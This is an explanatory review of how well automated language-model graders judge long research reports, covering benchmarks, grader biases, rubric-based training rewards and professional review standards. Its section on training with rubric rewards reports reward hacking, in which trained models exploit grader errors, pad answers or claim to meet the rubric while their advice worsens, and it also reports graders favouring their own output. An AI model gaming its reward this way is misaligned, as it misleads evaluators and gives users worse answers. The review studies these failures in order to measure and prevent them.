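A report can reach an unsound conclusion from true claims. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators read pairs of reports and chose the one with the better logic. Their agreement was modest without a rubric (kappa 0.37) but rose to 0.71 when they had criteria written for each pair, so people can judge reasoning fairly consistently if they know what to look for.

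Using a rubric, sixteen off-the-shelf language models matched the annotators' choice on 43% to 74% of the pairs from research-agent benchmarks. A match counted only if the model gave the same verdict whichever report came first, so this test is stricter than the pairwise comparisons in most validation studies.

Zhao and colleagues also planted specific faults in reports and found that OpenAI's o3 was relatively easy to fool when a report lacked a link between its evidence and its conclusion. They suggest that models trained to reason at length may fill such gaps themselves. With the bus sentence, a grader might assume that Voltara supplies most Polish buses and find the forecast reasonable without noticing the gap.

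Ben Avraham and colleagues planted circular arguments and unsupported claims in reports on ten questions while keeping the writing fluent. RACE scores fell by about 9% on average, while scores from a grader that could search and had a plan for testing the argument fell by about 40%. Part of the gap comes from RACE's formula, because a 9% fall from a score of 50% means the report earned about 17% fewer points. But several of the flawed reports scored higher under RACE than the sound versions, which can't be an effect of the formula. Ten questions are too few to establish how well the searching grader would do in general, and the low agreement on argument flaws in RubricAtlas is another reason for caution.

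### Traps in consulting files

The consulting benchmark that Asthana and colleagues published in May 2026 uses traps to test whether an agent chooses the right inputs. In one task, a clothing company must choose between a fixed freight contract for $9.9 million and the spot market, where it would pay for fuel separately. One file gives a fuel price of $400 a ton, but company policy requires using the current market price, which was about $620 at the time.

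| Fuel price per ton | Cost on the spot market | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| $400, from the file | $8.19 million | spot market |
| $620, market price | $9.97 million | fixed contract |

The arithmetic is correct in both rows, and some agents used the $400. A grader that only checked the multiplication, or checked whether the fuel price appeared in the client's files, would pass a report that recommended the wrong option. The grader also needs the market price on the day the agent did the work, because the right answer can change with it. The task was written for an expected price between $600 and $650, and the spot market is the cheaper option only when the price is below about $611.

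The benchmark could detect such mistakes because its writers had prepared a specific check for each trap and former consultants did the grading. A second consultant reviewed the scores, recalculated the final answer and opened cited sources. The graders found that Claude Opus 4.6 had cited an electronics data sheet and two Stack Overflow programming questions to support an analysis of delivery riders in India. All three pages were real, so a check for broken links would have missed the problem.

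This review probably caught many grading errors, but it doesn't measure how often consultants agree, because the second consultant checked only whether the first one's scores were defensible. Asthana and colleagues didn't test an automated grader, though one could probably apply a criterion such as "uses the current fuel price instead of $400". Someone who understood the task still had to write that criterion first.

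### DeepFinance: correct calculations from the wrong inputs

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests similar skills on longer assignments. Its 21 tasks in private equity and investment banking would take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each comes with about 19 files and 84 criteria written by experts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, though the top four systems were statistically tied.

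Agents often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, they used the wrong earnings figure to work out how much a company could borrow. In a drug royalty task, they applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel. In an acquisition task, the buyer could save $1.25 million by choosing a later closing date. Several leading models noticed that the buyer had the right to choose the date, but none used that right to lower the offer.

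The grading can detect these mistakes because it covers the agent's working as well as its final answer. Separate criteria ask whether the results are right, whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence, and whether that evidence supports its assumptions. The acquisition task shows why the working matters. Two new products both need one shared approval, with a 95% chance of success, and then each needs its own field trial, with a 90% chance. The probability that both succeed is

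0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77%

The buyer's rules exclude the products from the valuation if this figure is below 80%. An analyst who mistakenly counted the shared approval twice would get 73% and also exclude the products. A grader that checked only this decision would miss the error, but one of the task's criteria requires the analyst to count the approval only once.

A single wrong input can make an agent fail many criteria, because later results depend on it. Hahn and colleagues warn against treating each failed criterion as a separate reasoning error.

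The tasks are better validated than the grades. Experts checked that the files contained enough information, that the evidence supported the model answers, and that the rubrics allowed other valid solutions. Reviewers also traced disputed grades back to the files and the agent's working. But the paper doesn't report how often the graders agreed with independent experts, or whether the graders were people or models. The 22 systems attempted each task ten times, which required about 390,000 verdicts, so the grading was probably automated. Reviewing disputed grades could also miss errors that nobody questioned, as in DeepFact.

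### Which errors still need a specialist

Current graders are most reliable when given a specific claim and the passage that should support it. A firm could reasonably use one to find broken links, irrelevant sources and figures that don't match the cited page. The firm should expect false alarms, so someone should open the source before removing a claim. Graders can also check calculations and look for known traps if the rubric gives the correct inputs.

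A grader that searches is better at helping a specialist check technical claims than at replacing the specialist. The best checker in DeepFact still accepted many unsupported claims, but its evidence helped specialists find errors they had missed on their own.

Specialists are still needed for errors that no criterion anticipates, particularly missing counter-evidence, unsuitable inputs and conclusions that don't follow. They shouldn't have to search for these unaided in a long report. A firm could use a grader to clear up routine citation problems, then have a specialist examine the few claims and assumptions that would change the recommendation if they were wrong. In the bus report, the specialist would start by checking who buys Voltara's batteries.

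## Whether scores follow quality or appearance

An automated grader can miss unsound reasoning and still agree well with experts. Careful analysts often write longer and better organised reports, so a grader that responds only to length or polish will seem to recognise quality.

Suppose that report length correlates at 0.6 with true quality, and that experts' ratings correlate at 0.8 with true quality. If the experts' errors are unrelated to length, a program that only counts words would correlate at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 with the experts' ratings. That would be higher than the 0.40 that the plain prompt in DeepResearch Bench achieved within tasks. But anyone could raise a weak report's score on the word counter by padding it.

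Ordinary validation can miss a length bias. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' requests, works through simulated data with this bias built in. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the models' scores. The tutorial's checks on consistency and agreement all missed the bias. Only a separate test of whether length raised the models' scores more than the human scores detected it.

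A stronger test makes some edits that change a report's quality and others that don't, then checks whether only the first kind changes the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing automated graders, includes edits that reverse a text's meaning and edits that only reformat it, paraphrase it or change its length. RubricAtlas's deletion and padding tests follow the same logic. *Super Research* (2026) describes a subtler version, which removes one to three facts or logical links from a report's reasoning.

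### CompareDR: 80 choices between reports

*CompareDR*, a benchmark from November 2026, includes a conventional comparison with human preferences and a test with deliberate changes. Its developers, at the Chinese company Meituan and several research institutions, took 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. They collected one report per task from each of nine research agents, 360 in all.

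The grading method uses 1,099 criteria, 776 to score a single report from 1 to 5 and 323 to compare two reports on the same task, mostly on reasoning, synthesis and readability. For most comparisons, a language model first maps each report's claims and how they support one another, then finds the passages that bear on each criterion. If a claim could change a verdict, a second model opens the cited source and searches for further evidence if needed. Grading the 360 reports took at least 688 million tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes), or about 1.9 million per report.

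For the human comparison, a member of the project team read 80 pairs of reports without seeing which agents had written them or how the grader had judged them. The reviewer picked the better report in each pair or called a tie. The developers compared these choices with the verdicts of four grading methods.

| Grading method | Pairs matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CompareDR's full method | 69 of 80 | 86.25% |
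| Direct prompt to choose between the full reports | 67 of 80 | 83.75% |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 of 80 | 78.75% |
| The method of the benchmark each task came from | 51 of 80 | 63.75% |

The full method beat the direct prompt by only two pairs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the study doesn't establish that the full method improves agreement.

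The full method also identified none of the seven pairs the reviewer called ties. On the other 73 pairs, it picked the reviewer's choice 69 times, or 95%. Experts agreed with each other far less often, 55% to 68% of the time, in the studies by Hwang and Du and their colleagues. The difference probably doesn't mean that the grader is better than an expert, because the sample deliberately included pairs with large gaps in automated scores, which are probably easier to judge. The reviewer also worked on the project and may have shared the developers' idea of a good report. There was only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often a second person would have made the same choices.

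### Source checks that changed nothing

Agreement stayed at 69 of 80 pairs when the developers left the source-check results out of the scores. With so few pairs, they could have missed a small benefit from the checks, but two other explanations are more interesting.

One explanation is that the checks had little weight in the total. A typical task has two or three criteria that score a single report's evidence, and under the benchmark's formula, lowering one of those scores by one level lowers the report's total by about 1.4 points out of 100. In one case, a report by Google's agent on removing alcohol from wine described one technology but cited a study of a different one. The check found the mismatch, and the grader lowered one evidence score from 4 to 3. A change that small will rarely affect which of two reports scores higher unless they are nearly equal.

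The other explanation is that the reviewer's choices didn't depend much on whether claims were true. The procedure had the reviewer compare two long reports but didn't require opening their sources. If a false claim had no effect on the reviewer's choice, a grader couldn't improve its agreement by finding it. The full method agreed with the reviewer on evidence in only 58.75% of pairs, compared with 78.75% on reasoning. A developer who selected graders by their agreement with these preferences would have no reason to pay for source checks, even if the checks worked perfectly.

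The developers also found errors in the checks. In some cases the checker confused publication years, and in others the grader lowered a score because a source was inaccessible.

### CompareDR: 120 deliberate revisions

For the second test, the developers chose one report per task and planned a better, a worse and an equally good revision of it. The plans changed the analysis, the qualification of claims, the synthesis or the presentation but kept the facts and topics the same, so the test is good for separating quality from coverage. An OpenAI model made the edits, and people then confirmed that all 120 revisions had turned out as planned. The 100% confirmation rate may mean that the edits were obvious, or that the people checking them knew what each edit was supposed to do.

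A grading method passed if its score rose for a better revision, fell for a worse one, and stayed within a set margin for an equal one. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. One revision lacked a score from one of the methods, so the results cover 119.

| Grading method | Better revisions recognised | Worse revisions recognised | Equal revisions recognised | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.0% | 47.5% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
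| Same criteria, each report scored separately | 15.0% | 35.0% | 74.4% | 41.2% |
| RACE | 30.0% | 50.0% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| The method of the benchmark each task came from | 52.5% | 40.0% | 15.4% | 36.1% |

RACE agreed with experts on 71% of pairs in DeepResearch Bench, but here it did only slightly better than guessing. Two versions of one report are much closer than reports by two agents, but a developer who wants to know whether last week's change improved an agent needs to detect these smaller differences. The figures for all four methods are also somewhat too high because each method's margin was chosen using these same revisions.

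The full method did much better than the others, apparently because it compares reports directly instead of scoring each one separately. But the study didn't include the direct prompt, which also compares reports and had done almost as well as the full method on the 80 pairs. The direct prompt might have done just as well here at a much lower cost.

The full method detected most improvements but missed more than half of the degradations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The rewriting model may have polished every report, including those it was supposed to make worse, and the grader may have given higher scores for the polish. RACE showed the opposite pattern on the same revisions, so any such polish didn't raise scores with every grader. Whatever the cause, a firm using this method to monitor an agent could easily miss a decline in quality.

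The developers also tested whether the grader noticed the change in the quality that each edit had targeted.

| Quality targeted | Full method | Same criteria, each report scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Reasoning | 32 of 56 | 27 of 56 |
| Synthesis | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Evidence | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Responsiveness to the question | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

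The full method was right 20 more times, and 15 of those concerned readability. In this test, it was therefore clearly better at judging presentation but only slightly better at judging analysis.

### Long documents

Long reports make this harder, because a report can contain a lot of relevant material and still not answer the question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on six collections of long texts, including research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 judgments for graders to reproduce, on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. Earlier tests of graders mostly used texts of a few hundred tokens.

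Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the graders matched the reference judgments 56% of the time on average, and the best combination reached 67%. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from guessing between two texts. The comparison is rough because a grader that gives two reports the same score is marked wrong unless the experts also called a tie. Chen and colleagues also counted it as a mistake when a model refused to grade a text or the text was too long for its input.

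The results for research reports are less reassuring than DeepResearch Bench's own results. Chen and colleagues graded the 200 reports from that benchmark and 640 new ones in Chinese and English that kept their original Word format, including tables and figures.

| Reports | Plain prompt | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| New reports, Word format | 41.8% | 47.9% |

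A rubric helped with both collections, but much less with the new reports, which look more like what a client would receive. The collections also differ in their tasks, their annotators and probably their share of ties, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

A model grader can give a high score to a report that covers related material but misses the user's question. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, most of them on general software syntax and related topics, and gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. The model Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a data connection method from Anthropic, and the report described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85 and people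 gave it 5.37. Part of each gap may only mean that Qwen3-Max gives high scores in general.

Length alone doesn't explain the graders' poor results. Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each collection into four groups by length. For the new research reports and the scientific surveys, accuracy generally fell as texts got longer. It didn't for creative writing, and for DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group.

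### Length, order and authorship

A grader can be less accurate on long reports without favouring them. Han and colleagues checked DEER for favouritism and found almost no correlation between length and score across 800 reports, and little within most tasks. This is good evidence that agents can't earn high scores on DEER just by writing more. It doesn't rule out a bias entirely, because a fair grader would have given the longer reports lower scores if they were worse.

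*DeepResearch RewardBench* removes length as a clue by comparing reports whose lengths differ by no more than 10%. Six of the eight general language models it tested picked the higher-ranked report in at least 80% of 160 pairs. Eight of the nine models trained to output a score did so in only 59% to 68%. However, the rankings came from other automated graders, and people only removed cases where they disagreed completely. The general models can therefore reproduce those graders' rankings without relying on length, but both the graders and the models could still give higher scores for dense tables or a confident tone.

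The order in which a grader sees two reports can have a large effect on which one it prefers. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues showed graders each pair in both orders and counted how often they picked the same position twice, which meant preferring a different report each time. A grader that guessed at random would do this half the time.

| Grader | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
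| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

On the medical reviews, GPT-5.2 was about as consistent as random guessing. In *CompareDR*, where the grader compares reports on one criterion at a time and is shown the relevant passages, GPT-5.5 reversed its choice of winner in only about 6% of judgments on 20 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 15%. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results prevents either report from benefiting from its position, but it can't recover the information lost when a grader's two judgments conflict.

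Graders also favour their own writing, and a rubric doesn't prevent this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested graders on tasks where a program can check every criterion. When a response had failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the response was their own. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several graders reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Epoch AI found that this preference can extend to choosing AI output over better human work.

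Ten points is a large difference on these leaderboards. In *CompareDR*'s main results, graded by GPT-5.5, OpenAI's agent beat Meituan's own LongCat by less than half a point. On a subset of 20 tasks and four agents, DeepSeek's model produced the same ranking as GPT-5.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro put LongCat first. The order of the top agents clearly depends on the grader, though this doesn't prove self-preference.

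### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers now use rubric scores to train research agents as well as test them. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, OpenAI has described training its agent partly on open-ended tasks graded with rubrics, and LongCat's developers also pair training questions with rubrics.

*DR.CREDIT* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical training procedure. The agent writes eight reports for each question, and an automated grader scores them against the question's rubric. Training then makes the choices behind above-average reports more likely and those behind below-average reports less likely. The run had 200 rounds of 32 questions each, so the grader scored about 51,000 reports, far more than experts could read. *DR.CREDIT* also rewards individual searches and page visits that find new evidence for a criterion. Other developers add further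 rewards to the rubric score. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the rubric accounts for half of the reward, format and citations for a fifth each, and search for a tenth.

The gains can be large. The untrained agent in *DR.CREDIT*, built on a small model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 37.6 on four benchmarks. Training it first to imitate another model's research and then with rubrics raised the average to 61.7, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 with the same tools. A small model may well be able to learn this much about research, but a habit of adding material that rubrics tend to reward would also raise the scores, because all four benchmarks use automated graders and three directly score how much of a rubric a report satisfies.

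In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) go further and let the agent research and write its own rubrics during training. They too measure the results on benchmarks. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* has a stronger human basis because its rubric generator learns from people's choices between reports, but it also measures the trained agent's gains on DeepResearch Bench.

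### How training can make a valid score invalid

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. One requires the right recommendation, and nine require relevant facts. Among untrained agents, those that find more facts usually give better recommendations too, so the score agrees well with expert judgment. Training then changes one agent as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
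| Chance of the right recommendation | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of including each fact | 40% | 80% |
| Expected score | 42% | 75% |

The score rises by 33 points while the agent becomes half as likely to give the right advice. Facts are easier to add than judgment, and the rubric gives the same credit for both. The earlier validation study was right about the untrained agents, but its results no longer apply because finding more facts no longer goes along with giving better advice. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* (2026) defines as a rise in an imperfect measure that lowers what the measure was supposed to represent.

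Experiments in medicine and science show this happening. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model once with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked both graders' verdicts. On medical answers the small model gave before this training, the weaker grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and the stronger one on 92.1%.

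During training, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the share of criteria newly marked as met by each grader that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Training rewards whatever gets a high score, including answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. An overall agreement rate that might look acceptable in a validation study before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

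Developers can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from another company regrade answers to new questions every 20 training steps, and tracks how far the two graders' scores diverge. This can reveal that the training grader's scores have become too high, but it can't reveal gaps in the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues found such a gap even with the stronger grader. With the rubric, the panel of three models rated the trained model's medical answers higher for 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel rated the untrained model's answers higher for 78.4%. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, but factual correctness was 0.85 points lower and conciseness 2.91 points lower. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. The study doesn't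 establish that this weighting caused the gap, and the panel may penalize long answers more than patients or doctors would.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause more directly. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its score for covering the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which ask whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became about four times as long. When the model was told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

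Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore their scores on the physicians' criteria, so length was only a symptom of the problem. Changing how the rubrics combined criteria helped. In the revised rubrics, an answer earned points for a group of related criteria only if it met all of them and avoided a specified serious failure. A model trained with these rubrics scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, up from 26.0 but still well below the untrained model. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, and no clinician confirmed the results.

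The same study shows how deliberately editing answers can expose a bad reward before anyone trains on it. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Training on this reward would therefore barely penalise an agent for omitting that advice.

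Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer or worse. In *Autorubric* (2026), training a model to follow detailed instructions raised its rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two graders without a rubric strongly preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing, though both preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Rubrics may work better as rewards when their criteria cover nearly everything the user wants.

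In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some trained responses earned high scores by asserting that they were correct or met the rubric. Late in one training run, all eight responses got full marks for 41% of questions, so the rubric could no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones on those questions.

### Gains in score and gains in expert ratings

The decisive test would be to have experts blindly judge a research agent's reports from before and after training. If rubric scores rose by 20 points and expert ratings barely moved, most of the gain would be an artefact of the rubric or the grader. No study published in 2026 seems to have made this comparison for research reports. *DR.CREDIT* and similar papers measure their gains on automated benchmarks, and the studies that found reward hacking in medicine and science used other models as judges.

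The closest human evidence is slightly older and concerns research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared plans written by one model before and after training on rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. Their average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the share of rubric items met rose from 73.8% to 79.8%. On a 100-point scale, these gains are about equal (5.8 and 6.0 points), so the higher rubric score seems to reflect a real improvement.

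This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to research agents. A plan makes fewer factual claims than a long report, so it offers fewer chances to gain points with false or irrelevant material. The rubric score also improved by only six points, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the weaker grader, the problem grew as training continued. Developers of research agents could run the same test with little extra work, since they usually keep the untrained version and already have questions they didn't use in training.

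## What professional use would require of an automated grader

Anyone who acts on an automated grade relies on several assumptions, and agreement with experts supports only some of them. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, an influential article on educational testing, recommends writing such assumptions out as an argument that leads from a performance to a decision, and then checking each step. Kane does not consider a use of scores valid if it depends on a doubtful assumption. For research reports, the argument has roughly five premises:

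1. The grader applies its criteria as intended.
2. The criteria represent the quality of a report.
3. The tasks represent the job.
4. The score predicts what matters once someone uses the report.
5. The remaining errors are tolerable.

Suppose an investment firm's research agent writes 1,000 reports on companies, and an automated grader passes 800 of them. The firm wants to tell its clients that 80% of the reports are sound. That claim would be wrong if the grader accepted a list of generic risks as an analysis of a particular company's risks (premise 1), or if no criterion covered whether the valuation used the right number of shares (premise 2). The firm may also have tested the grader on American software companies, although its clients ask about Indonesian nickel mines (premise 3). Even reports that experts admire might not lead to better investments (premise 4).

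Most validation studies test only the first premise. DEER and DRBench Pro provide some evidence on the second, and *GDPval* on the third. A study of the grader alone can't settle the fifth, because that premise depends on what the firm does with the grades.

### One grader, three decisions

The firm now picks 100 further reports at random, and experts accept or reject each one without seeing the grader's verdict.

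| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 62 | 17 | 79 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 79% of reports, for a kappa of 0.48. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision.

A firm choosing between two agents can tolerate a lenient grader if it is equally lenient with both. This grader overstates the agent's pass rate by 13 points, giving 79% instead of 66%. If it passed 76% of a rival's reports and overstated that rate by only 3 points, it would rank the rival lower even though the rival's true pass rate, 73%, is higher. Agreement rates can't rule this out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a system's score by as much as 1 − r. With 90% agreement on each agent,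 the grader is certain to rank the two correctly only if their pass rates differ by more than 20 points. Real biases are usually more alike than in this worst case, but the firm can only find out whether they are by having experts grade a sample of each agent's reports.

The same grader is quite useful for sending reports to review. If experts read only the 21 reports it failed, they would find 17 bad ones, while 21 reports picked at random would contain about seven. The relevant evidence for this use is the share of bad reports the grader catches for a given amount of reading. Because it catches only half of the bad reports, it is safe for deciding which reports experts read first but not which ones they skip, since those would be released unread.

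Of the 79 reports that passed, 17 were bad. That rate, 22% with a 95% interval from about 14% to 32%, is the important one for release without review. If a review costs $500 and would catch every bad report, skipping it saves money only if a bad report does less than about $2,300 of damage on average. Showing that catastrophic errors are rare requires much more evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed reports contain one, experts would have to read about 300 reports and find none, which would take 450 hours at the hour and a half per report that DEER's experts took. If they found one such error, they would need to read about 470 reports in total.

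### How intelligence agencies judge analysis

Professions that depend on written analysis have their own ways of judging it. US intelligence agencies, for example, use the directive ICD 203, which contains the ODNI standards on timeliness, alternatives and uncertainty. It includes several requirements that benchmarks for research agents rarely score.

The directive requires analysts to state uncertainty precisely. It defines terms for seven ranges of probability, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must also distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the evidence, and must not put both in the same sentence. For example, an analyst could write that a government will probably cancel a port contract by June, then say in the next sentence that confidence is low because the only source is a rival bidder. A report could meet a rubric criterion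 such as "discusses uncertainty" with only a paragraph of general caveats.

The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong, and name developments that would change their judgment. They must also say when a judgment differs from the agency's earlier ones and explain why. A benchmark that scores each report on its own can't check this last requirement.

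These standards are backed by a system of accountability. Each agency must review its own reports regularly, and the results of wider reviews go to Congress. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can complain to an independent ombuds. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes a process in which two raters assess a report and agree on a rating, then a third checks it. Raters explain their ratings in written comments, and the ratings go into a database, so someone could find out months later why a particular report passed. An automated grader can also write out its reasons, but a firm needs to store them with the exact version of the report and the grader, and make a named person responsible for the decision.

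Human raters don't apply these standards very reliably either. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. These closely match the first, second and fourth premises above.

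Fifteen raters at the University of Melbourne tested the first assumption. All had experience marking essays and received about two hours of training. They then rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the nine tradecraft standards.

| Raters averaged | Reliability (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Dropping the standard on visual information raised the reliability of three raters to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have. The raters were new to the rating scale and the problems were simpler than real ones, so experienced assessors of real reports might do better or worse. At these levels of reliability, though, a firm that relies on one human reviewer shouldn't assume that the reviewer is much more consistent than a model.

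The raters also complained, as users of benchmark rubrics often do, that the scale rewarded the presence of things over their quality, including headings that merely separated types of information. A report could score highly without answering the question. One of the standards calls for accurate judgments, but its rating scale measures only how clearly the report states them, presumably because nobody yet knows whether the judgments are right.

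### Equity research and medicine

FINRA's rule on equity research requires firms to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation, explain the valuation method behind a price target, and present the risks fairly. Once a firm has rated a stock for a year, its reports must include a chart of the share price that marks each change in the firm's rating or target. A client can then see, for example, whether the firm recommended buying just before the price halved. Benchmarks score a report only once, so they produce no such record.

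Automated graders have spread in medicine, a regulated field, before anyone has validated them properly. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found 49 studies that used a language model as a grader.

| Validation practice | Studies out of 49 |
|---|---|
| No human experts involved | 13 |
| No test for any bias in the grader | 36 |
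| Test of whether verdicts stay stable over time | 0 |
| Grader in routine use | 1 |

The studies that did involve experts used a median of three. The lack of stability tests matters because companies update and retire models. US guidance on medical AI that changes after approval calls for continuing evaluation. Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose stricter requirements for uses with higher clinical risk. A firm could apply the same idea to research reports by asking for more evidence before release than before review.

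### Whether a model may replace a human rater

An agreement rate alone doesn't establish how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches a group of human raters about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each accept or reject the same 100 reports. The test works as follows:

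1. Leave out Carla. For each report, compare her verdict with Anna's and Ben's, and compare the grader's verdict with theirs too.
2. Calculate the share of reports on which the grader matches Anna and Ben at least as well as Carla does, and the share on which Carla matches them at least as well as the grader does. A tie counts towards both shares.
3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than Carla's share minus an allowance, ε.
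4. Repeat this for Anna and Ben, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

Say the grader and Carla tie on 75 reports, the grader does better on 10 and Carla does better on 15. The grader's share is 85% and Carla's is 90%. The average difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the test statistic is

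t = (0.05 − ε) / 0.05

The grader succeeds against Carla with ε = 0.2, where t is −3, but not with ε = 0.1, where t is −1 and isn't significant. The allowance, ε, reflects the greater cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A grader can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Savings may justify this for a leaderboard, but a firm that wants to release reports without human review should choose ε based on the damage a bad report could do.

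Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten collections of human ratings. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed the test on comparisons of chatbot conversations or on the news summaries that Narayanan also used. With four examples, two models passed on the summaries. Results also varied within a collection: on images of skin lesions, every model tested passed for features involving colour but did poorly on those involving shape. A firm should run the test separately for each quality it cares about, since a grader might pass for coverage and fail for reasoning.

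The basic test has a weakness when nearly all reports are good. Suppose 90% of reports are sound, and each of the three experts is right 90% of the time, independently. A grader that passes every report without reading it would, on average, agree with the other two experts exactly as often as the third expert does. With an allowance of 0.2, it would easily pass the test. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced verdicts, and anyone grading mostly good reports should use it.

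*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three developers of the original test, instead measures how much agreement falls when the grader replaces a human. It repeatedly draws a random sample of reports and three human verdicts on each, then replaces one of the three with the grader's. The grader passes if the group's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) doesn't fall by more than a set margin, which by default is 10% of the human disagreement. In the example above, the experts' alpha is 0.39, so the margin is about 0.06. The grader that passes everything would lower alpha to 0.15, so it would fail.

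The newer test also works when different experts have read different reports, which is often the only practical arrangement for long reports because few experts have time to read a hundred. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used the prompting method that suited it best. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of report is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

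Both tests take the raters' shared judgment as the standard, so neither can detect mistakes that the raters and the model have in common. They also compare the model with a single rater, which resembles a firm replacing one of its three experts with a model that passed while the other two still read every report. Neither test examined replacing all three experts.

### Correcting the grades with a human sample

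A grader that isn't good enough to replace experts may still help estimate how many reports are sound, but only if some reports are also graded by humans. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a grader's comparisons alone aren't enough to determine whether it prefers a report for its quality or its presentation. Of the fifteen graders in that study, the cheap models strongly preferred longer text and the most capable ones didn't, so a firm has to check its own grader.

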